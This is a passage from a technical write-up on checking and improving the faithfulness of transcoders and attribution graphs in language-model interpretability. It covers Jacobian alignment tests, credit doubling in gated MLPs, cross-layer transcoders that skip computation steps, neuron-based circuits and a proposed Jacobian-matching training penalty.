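$$J_{\text{MLP}}^\top d = W_{\text{gate}}^\top\big(s_1 \odot W_{\text{down}}^\top d\big) + W_{\text{up}}^\top\big(s_2 \odot W_{\text{down}}^\top d\big)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the neuron sensitivities from the Jacobian formula, not sources. The transcoder's counterpart is $\sum_i (d \cdot d_i)\,u_i$ over the active features. After computing these two vectors, one only has to take their dot products with each $s$.

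The check has to cover the whole layer because one feature's mistake may cancel another's. Suppose the MLP again computes $\text{ReLU}(w)$ and the transcoder computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u + w) - \text{ReLU}(u)$$

with two features. When both are on, the output is $w$ and the derivative with respect to $u$ is zero, as in the MLP. If we compared only the feature that reads $u + w$ with the MLP, we would find a false dependence on $u$, although the other feature removes it.

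In this case, an edge can pass the check as part of a layer and still distort the node ranking. At $u = w = 1$, the two features contribute 2 and −1 to the output. Once we take absolute values, the embedding that wrote $u$ gets two thirds of the influence, even though its net effect is zero.

### Gated MLPs count credit twice

For a gated MLP, the effects $d^\top J_{\text{MLP}}\, s$ don't add up to the output, even when summed over every source. The earlier gated neuron $\text{ReLU}(p)\,q$ outputs 4 at $p = q = 2$, and its derivative with respect to each input is 2. If one source supplies $p$ and another supplies $q$, each gets a credit of $2 \times 2 = 4$, and the credits add up to 8. Each credit correctly predicts the effect of removing that source alone, which reduces the output from 4 to 0.

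Arora and colleagues show that this doubling is general. They replace the activation function $\text{SiLU}(p)$ with $p$ times a fixed number, so that each neuron is a product of two linear functions of the input. Doubling the input then quadruples the output, and by Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, the input times the gradient is twice the output. Their remedy, the half rule, divides the gradient by two at each such product. In the example, each source then gets 2, and the credits sum to 4. With the true derivative of SiLU, the factor varies with $p$ and is about 2.24 at $p = 2$.

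A transcoder with no encoder biases behaves differently, since its edges sum to its activations. It might give each source a credit of 2, and the edge check would then show a twofold disagreement for both sources, although the transcoder divides the credit correctly. (A bias can remove the disagreement. The feature $\text{ReLU}(2p + 2q - 4)$ outputs 4 and has the same derivatives as the neuron at this point.)

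For gated models, it therefore makes sense to compare both the raw numbers and each source's share of the total. The shares show whether the graph divides credit correctly among the sources, and the raw numbers predict the effect of a small change in one source. Shares become unstable when positive and negative effects nearly cancel, because the total is then close to zero. If an important edge fails on both measures, one can remove the source and rerun both layers, which avoids using the derivative.

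### Cross-layer transcoders can skip a step

Lange and colleagues show in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a two-step computation with a one-step one. They built a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first MLP computes the two XORs, and its second MLP combines them with AND. The cross-layer transcoder they trained reproduced both MLPs' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, while transcoders trained separately on each layer kept both steps. They argue that the sparsity penalty encourages this, because letting an active feature write to another layer adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there. One reader replied that they should test inputs other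 than the 16 in training, since an unfaithful circuit only matters if it predicts the wrong behaviour on new inputs. Lange answered that two different circuits could agree even on new inputs. Another reader doubted that the skipped step mattered, since a single layer could compute the whole function. Lange replied that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps.

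The edge check detects the skipped step. When both XORs are true, the first MLP writes two 1s that the second MLP reads. The second MLP's derivative with respect to each is 1, so the first MLP's output has an effect of 2 through the second MLP. It has no effect through the transcoder, because no active transcoder feature reads it.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a real model, on a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. With separate transcoders for each layer, the graph has a chain of Copenhagen features seven steps long. Some of them activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. With a cross-layer transcoder, the Copenhagen chain is reduced to features in layer 1, and the interaction with Denmark disappears from the graph. This graph is easier to read, but it omits part of the computation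 if the original model has this interaction.

### How many graph nodes match a neuron

In the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, nearly all the Jacobian alignment came from neuron features, so it matters how many of a graph's nodes are neuron features. They drew up to 200 graphs for each of nine transcoders, on short prompts where the model correctly predicted the next token, and counted the neuron features in the early, middle and late thirds of the layers. For this count, they classed a feature as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the same neuron. The next table gives the results for six of the nine transcoders, with each graph pruned to the 25 most influential features per token.

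| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 2B (cross-layer) | 11% | 34% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 11% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27% | 54% | 46% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 22% | 63% | 53% |

In late layers the share was at least 40% for every transcoder except the one for Llama 3.2 1B, and in early layers it never exceeded 33%. Stricter pruning lowered the early share in most models but left the late share about the same. In most of the Gemma graphs, the late share was highest just before the token that produced the prediction.

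The late part of a graph, which shows how the model produces its output token, therefore has better support than the early part, which shows which words in the prompt mattered. Few complete paths contain only neuron features. If a path in Gemma 3 4B had one feature from each third, and the shares in the table were independent probabilities, all three would be neuron features about 2% of the time.

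A feature that matches a neuron can still have wrong edges. If its encoder has a cosine of 0.6 with the neuron's read direction, the two are 53 degrees apart and 64% of the encoder's squared length lies along other directions, so the edges could still attribute a good deal of the feature's activation to the wrong source. Edges may also be correct without a match, since a feature might correctly combine several neurons.

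### Three case studies

Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied three behaviours in detail, of which arithmetic has the strongest causal evidence. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and zeroing those neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for features that write into the same small subspace as these neurons, and found the most, 87, in one with about 131,000 features. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%.

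Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this drop to the features that match neurons, but their detailed results are less clear. Removing only the 63 features with closely matching decoders left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing only the other 24, which they consider artifacts of incomplete training, had no noticeable effect. But if the 24 did nothing, removing all 87 should also have left accuracy near 75%. Perhaps each group can partly compensate for the loss of the other. It may also be that once the signal is weak enough, a small further loss changes many answers. Reversing the sign of the 63 features' contributions, for instance, lowered accuracy to 43.7%.

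The ablation tests the features' outputs. Some evidence about their inputs comes from comparing activation patterns across all pairs of operands from 1 to 99, where the 63 features had an average correlation of 0.78 with their neurons. Because the two operands vary independently, this comparison would reveal a feature that confused one with the other. But if two earlier layers both carry the first operand, their signals stay correlated across all the pairs, so the comparison can't show which layer the feature reads, and an attribution graph needs that information.

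The line-break case has a similar gap. Language models can track their position in a line of fixed-width text, and some features respond most strongly at a particular character position. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and ran them through Gemma 3 4B. Of the eight layer-20 features with the cleanest peaks, seven each tracked a single neuron that peaked at the same position. Most of the seven also matched their neuron's weights, but one matched only its neuron's activity. That feature is a good candidate for the edge check because it responds at the same positions as the neuron but has a different encoder.

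The eight features were also the best examples. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for having a peak, and only 27 of them were neuron features.

In the "red" case, Gemma 3 4B is prompted to translate the Russian word for red and does so correctly. Three neurons in layer 22 respond to the word, but none is specific to red. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained has two features that fire only on "red" and don't closely match any neuron. A weighted sum of four neurons' write directions approximates the two features' decoders with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for the best single neuron.

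That is reasonable evidence that these features write what a small group of neurons writes. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report the same calculation for the encoders, so it is unclear whether the features also read what those neurons read. The graph also depends on the transcoder. With one of the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders, the pruned graph for the same prompt contained only neuron features for the three neurons, including one that also responds to both "red" and "transparent".

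### Circuits built directly from neurons

One way to check a transcoder graph is to compare it with a graph of the MLP's own neurons. A neuron's read direction comes from the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on a learned encoder that could be wrong. Arora and colleagues draw such graphs with RelP, a gradient method that needs one backward pass. RelP freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, treats the activation function as multiplication by a fixed number, and applies the half rule.

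One test of the method used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Neurons were ranked on 300 training examples, and all but the top ones were set to their average activations. On 40 held-out examples for each type of sentence, about 200 neurons were enough to restore almost all of the original model's preference for the correct verb. Ablating those neurons instead removed nearly all of it. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output needed about 100 times as many units.

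They also tested the edges by starting from the top 1,000 neurons and keeping only the strongest 100,000 or so connections. The circuit still recovered over 80% of the preference. RelP did best when the edges covered only direct effects, as they do in transcoder graphs.

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 of the graph's 257 neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic researchers had found the same groups in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. Changing the strength of a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with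 the state instead of its capital.

Neuron graphs also rely on approximations. The half rule splits credit evenly between the two inputs that a gated neuron multiplies, even though removing either one might reduce the neuron's output to zero. Both kinds of graph also freeze attention and normalisation, so they can agree with each other and both be wrong about effects that pass through those parts. A graph with hundreds of neurons, many of which respond to several concepts, is also hard for a person to read. Arora and colleagues consider this the main limitation.

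However, a cross-check doesn't require interpreting the neurons. One can compute how much influence each input token has in the two graphs, for the same prompt and output, and see where the values differ. In the two-source example, all the influence in the neuron graph would come from the head and none from the embedding. The edge check can then show which layer causes a difference.

Replacement scores are not a good way to decide between the graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron graphs score lower than graphs from *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders when both have 10 to 100 active units per token. The score measures how much of the influence on the output runs from the input tokens through features instead of starting at error terms. The transcoder in the two-source example would get a perfect score.

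## Adding the Jacobian mismatch to the training loss

Researchers could also use the Jacobian comparison during training, by adding the mismatch to the loss. Olah tried this in August 2025 on a toy problem where the right features are known in advance. (Examples and calculations without a named source are again direct calculations.)

### A transcoder that memorises one input

The layer to imitate takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, which two ReLU neurons per coordinate can do exactly:

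$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1 with some fixed probability and zero otherwise. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh sparsity penalty learns these features almost exactly. With an ordinary penalty on the sum of activations, it tends to learn duplicates as well.

Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, all equal to $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder developed a new feature, which Olah calls a datapoint feature:

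$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

One transcoder feature fired on $p$ and wrote $p$, and the features for the first three coordinates rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$. The original layer has no mechanism for $p$ as a whole, so the transcoder had memorised something the layer had not.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the datapoint feature fires only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. It gives exactly the right output at $p$, so one active feature replaces three. A rotated feature such as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3)$ is off at $p$ and still correct when $x_1$ is the only nonzero coordinate, but it fires wrongly when $x_2$ alone is negative. Memorising $p$ therefore reduces accuracy somewhat on other inputs.

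A datapoint feature of this kind needs both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty. Olah varied the two and found that their product determines whether the feature forms. This makes sense because the feature avoids the penalty on two active features each time $p$ appears. The average reduction in the penalty is therefore proportional to the frequency of $p$ times the penalty strength, and it must outweigh the lost accuracy for the feature to form.

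The output error at $p$ doesn't reveal the problem, but the Jacobian does. For the three coordinates that equal 1, and with the values of $\lambda$ and $b$ above, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their cosine is 0.58. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the target lowers only the first output, while the transcoder lowers all three. An attribution graph would credit each output equally to three inputs, two of which have no effect on it.

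In a language model, a start marker can produce such a repeated input. If every training sequence begins with the same marker, the residual vector at that position is always identical, because there are no earlier tokens to change it. In sequences of 128 tokens, this vector would make up 0.8% of the training inputs unless the researchers removed it.

### Penalising the difference

Olah added a term to the loss for the squared difference between the Jacobians, which we can write with a strength $\mu$:

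$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty} + \mu\,\lVert J - J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

Olah estimated the new term with random probe vectors. In the example above, the new term is $6\mu$ at $p$, since six entries are each wrong by 1.

The Jacobian penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three coordinates in $p$ stayed slightly rotated, so the transcoder was still not an exact copy of the target. Olah doesn't explain the remaining rotation. The loss still included the sparsity penalty, which may have continued to favour features that fired less on $p$.

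To see why the penalty can correct an encoder when the output error can't, compare their gradients. The output error changes an encoder only along the training input $x$ (with plain gradient descent). For an active feature $j$ and a probe $v$, the gradient of the new term is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u_j}\,\lVert (J - J_{\text{TC}})v\rVert^2 = -2\,\big[d_j \cdot (J - J_{\text{TC}})v\big]\,v$$

This points along $v$, which is random, so over many probes the penalty can correct the encoder in every direction, including those along which the data never varies. In the earlier example with two identical sources, gradient descent stopped at the encoder weights $(0.9, 0.1)$ because the output was already perfect. The Jacobian penalty would move them to the true values, $(0, 1)$.

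The penalty has no gradient for the biases or for inactive features. It can change an active feature's encoder and decoder weights, but it gives no direct signal about when a feature should switch on.

Olah calls the note very preliminary, asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting, and says he has low confidence in every claim. The acknowledgements mention colleagues who were studying the harder question of how the ideas relate to real models, but the note includes none of that work.

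No published work appears to have tried the penalty on a language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026), a survey, still lists Jacobian matching as a proposed solution. The closest method is that of Farnik and colleagues, who trained with a Jacobian term on language models, but their term makes the Jacobian sparse and doesn't compare two layers.

The added computation is unlikely to be the obstacle. In Gemma 3 4B, one product $Jv$ takes about 79 million multiplications once the neuron sensitivities are known. Computing the encoder's pre-activations in a transcoder with 262,144 features already takes about 671 million per token.

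### Derivative matching in dense networks

Training on derivatives is older than transcoders. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) trained networks to match both the values and the derivatives of a target function. This significantly reduced test error on six of seven benchmark functions. On the seventh, Ackley's function, which has a very bumpy surface, matching derivatives did worse until there was enough data to capture the bumps. They also trained small networks to imitate larger ones that played three Atari games, and the small networks matched the larger ones more closely when the loss included derivatives. The gains were largest with little training data.

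Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that matching Jacobians is nearly the same as matching outputs on slightly noisy inputs. If $f$ is the original network, $g$ is the imitation, and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+\xi) - g(x+\xi)\rVert^2 \approx \lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert J_f - J_g\rVert_F^2$$

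For smooth activation functions, there is another term of the same order, which goes to zero as the output error does. In experiments on image datasets, Jacobian penalties improved imitation, robustness to noise, and transfer to new tasks.

This suggests a simpler way to train a transcoder, by adding noise to its input and having it predict the real MLP's output on that noisy input. In the earlier example with two nearly identical sources, gradient descent corrected the sum of the two encoder weights about 400 times faster than their difference. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1 to each source reduces that ratio to about 20.

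One can also add more noise in some directions than in others. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) adds the most noise along the dimensions that a classifier uses as shortcuts, and shows that this amounts to penalizing the classifier's Jacobian and curvature along those dimensions. For a transcoder, it would be natural to add the most noise along directions in which correlated sources differ. The goal would be for the transcoder to respond to the noise as the MLP does, rather than to stop responding to it as the classifier should.

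The earlier results don't carry over directly, because the imitating networks were dense. With $k$ active features, a transcoder can match at most $k$ of the MLP's singular directions, so the penalty can't fall below the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. Some of the unmatched part may be a by-product of superposition that isn't worth copying, as Olah suspects. Training also has to balance the penalty against sparsity, since activating more features makes the Jacobian easier to match.

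The finding about small datasets may still apply to rare features, because even a long training run contains few relevant examples for them. Derivatives should help most with these features.

### Lowering the penalty without fixing the features

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of inputs, and any choice of outputs and derivatives at those inputs, there is a ReLU network that matches them all. Matching the Jacobian perfectly on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a match anywhere else.

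Olah observed that a transcoder could exploit this through what is known in research on adversarial attacks as gradient masking. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can barely fire and still have a large effect on the Jacobian. For example, $\text{ReLU}(100a - 99.9)$ has an activation of only 0.1 at $a = 1$, but its slope there is 100.

Suppose again that the MLP computes $\text{ReLU}(w)$, that $u$ always equals $w$ in training, and that the transcoder computes

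$$\text{ReLU}(u) + 0.01\,\text{ReLU}(100w - 99.9) - 0.01\,\text{ReLU}(100u - 99.9)$$

At $u = w = 1$, the transcoder's output is exactly 1 and its derivative is $(0, 1)$, so both match the MLP's. But the first feature still produces almost all of the output, and it reads the wrong source. If a researcher lowers $w$ to 0.4, the MLP's output drops to 0.4 while the transcoder's stays at 0.999.

An ordinary sparsity penalty does little to prevent this. If it multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, each masking feature adds only 0.001 to the penalty, compared with 1 for the main feature. Olah reports that a tanh penalty helps significantly because it comes closer to counting active features. How much it helps depends on how steep the tanh is. Shabalin and Piotrowski use $\tanh(4 z_i \lVert d_i\rVert)$ in their JumpReLU training, which would add about 0.004 for each masking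 feature, still very little. With 1,000 in place of 4, each would add 0.76. A TopK transcoder is partly protected, since each masking feature takes up one of its $k$ places.

Olah also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is cheap to compute:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}} \lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

In the example, this sum is 3 for the masked transcoder and 1 for a correct one that computes $\text{ReLU}(w)$. Olah offers this as an idea and reports no test of it.

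A transcoder can also lower the squared difference by responding too weakly to its input. If its Jacobian has a cosine of 0.3 with the MLP's, the squared difference is smallest when the transcoder's Jacobian is 30% as large as the MLP's. The transcoder can keep its outputs right by increasing its biases. For example, $\text{ReLU}(0.3a + 0.7)$ matches $\text{ReLU}(a)$ at $a = 1$, but its slope there is 0.3 instead of 1. The cosine doesn't depend on the Jacobians' sizes, so anyone training with the penalty should also track the ratio of those sizes.

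Once the Jacobian mismatch is part of the loss, a good alignment score is no longer independent evidence that the transcoder depends on the right inputs. Measuring the score on new text doesn't solve this, because masking features can fire there too. Making larger changes to the input is a better test, as long as they go in both directions. In the masked example, raising $w$ to 1.1 gives the correct output of 1.1, and only lowering $w$ reveals the error.

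Two other tests don't use derivatives. One is Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison between clean inputs and inputs with earlier layers' errors. The other is to train a transcoder on a layer whose neurons are sparse by design, such as the one in *Sparse Transformer*, and compare its encoders with the true read directions. A Jacobian penalty that works should bring the encoders closer to those directions than ordinary training does, so this is a good first trial before moving to a full-sized language model.

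### Skip connections

Researchers have also tried to improve transcoders without changing the loss. Paulo and colleagues found that adding a linear skip connection reduced the output error without making the features less interpretable, but they didn't measure Jacobian alignment.

The score would probably rise because the skip connection can have full rank, but the features might not improve. If the MLP's average Jacobian accounted for 10% of the total squared size of its Jacobians, a skip connection equal to that average would score about 0.32 by itself, which is as high as the transcoders for Gemma 3 4B score at layer 22.

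A skip connection also leaves part of the computation unexplained. In an attribution graph, a source could affect later layers through the linear map without passing through any feature. The total credit might be right, but the graph would have no feature we could use to interpret what the layer did with the information.

### Starting encoders at neuron directions

Shabalin and Piotrowski changed the initialisation instead. Many of their TopK features had stayed close to their random initial weights, so they initialised each encoder to the read direction of a randomly chosen MLP neuron, with a little noise, and the decoders to zero. With what they called neuron initialisation, training reached the same loss faster and left fewer features that never fired.

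The share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the share for decoders rose from 12% to 93%. The decoder result is better evidence that training found something in the MLP, because the decoders started at zero, while the encoders started at neuron directions and this kind of training often moves them little. In a transcoder with 32 active features, 69% of the features still failed a stricter test that requires the encoder and decoder to match the same neuron.

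In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, some features kept an encoder close to a neuron's but never developed a matching decoder. Such a feature reads roughly the same input as the neuron but writes a different output, so its contribution to the Jacobian can still be wrong.

For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the Jacobian alignment of neuron initialisation and two related methods. One ties each feature to a parent neuron and lets the feature fire only when that neuron is among the most active. The other starts from neuron directions and does change the loss, adding a term that pulls each feature's weights towards a combination of four neurons.

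| Transcoder | Output error | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 32 active | 19.5% | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Neuron initialisation, 32 active | 20.9% | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Parent neurons, 32 active | 22.1% | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| Four-neuron loss term, 32 active | 21.3% | 1.38 | 0.232 |
| Random start, 64 active | 16.6% | 0.77 | 0.276 |

Among the methods with 32 active features, neuron initialisation had the highest alignment, but the gain was only 0.013, measured on one layer without error bars. Doubling the number of active features raised alignment by 0.051. Neuron initialisation made the output error slightly worse but improved the KL divergence.

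This gain is surprisingly small, given that neuron features accounted for nearly all the alignment in the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders. With the four-neuron loss term, about two thirds of all features closely matched a neuron in both encoder and decoder, yet the alignment rose by only 0.007. Duplicate features may be part of the reason. A transcoder with 262,144 features has about 13 for each of the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. If several near-copies of one neuron fire together, they take up several of the 32 active features but add little more to the Jacobian than one copy would. Counting how many different neurons the active features match on each token would test this explanation.
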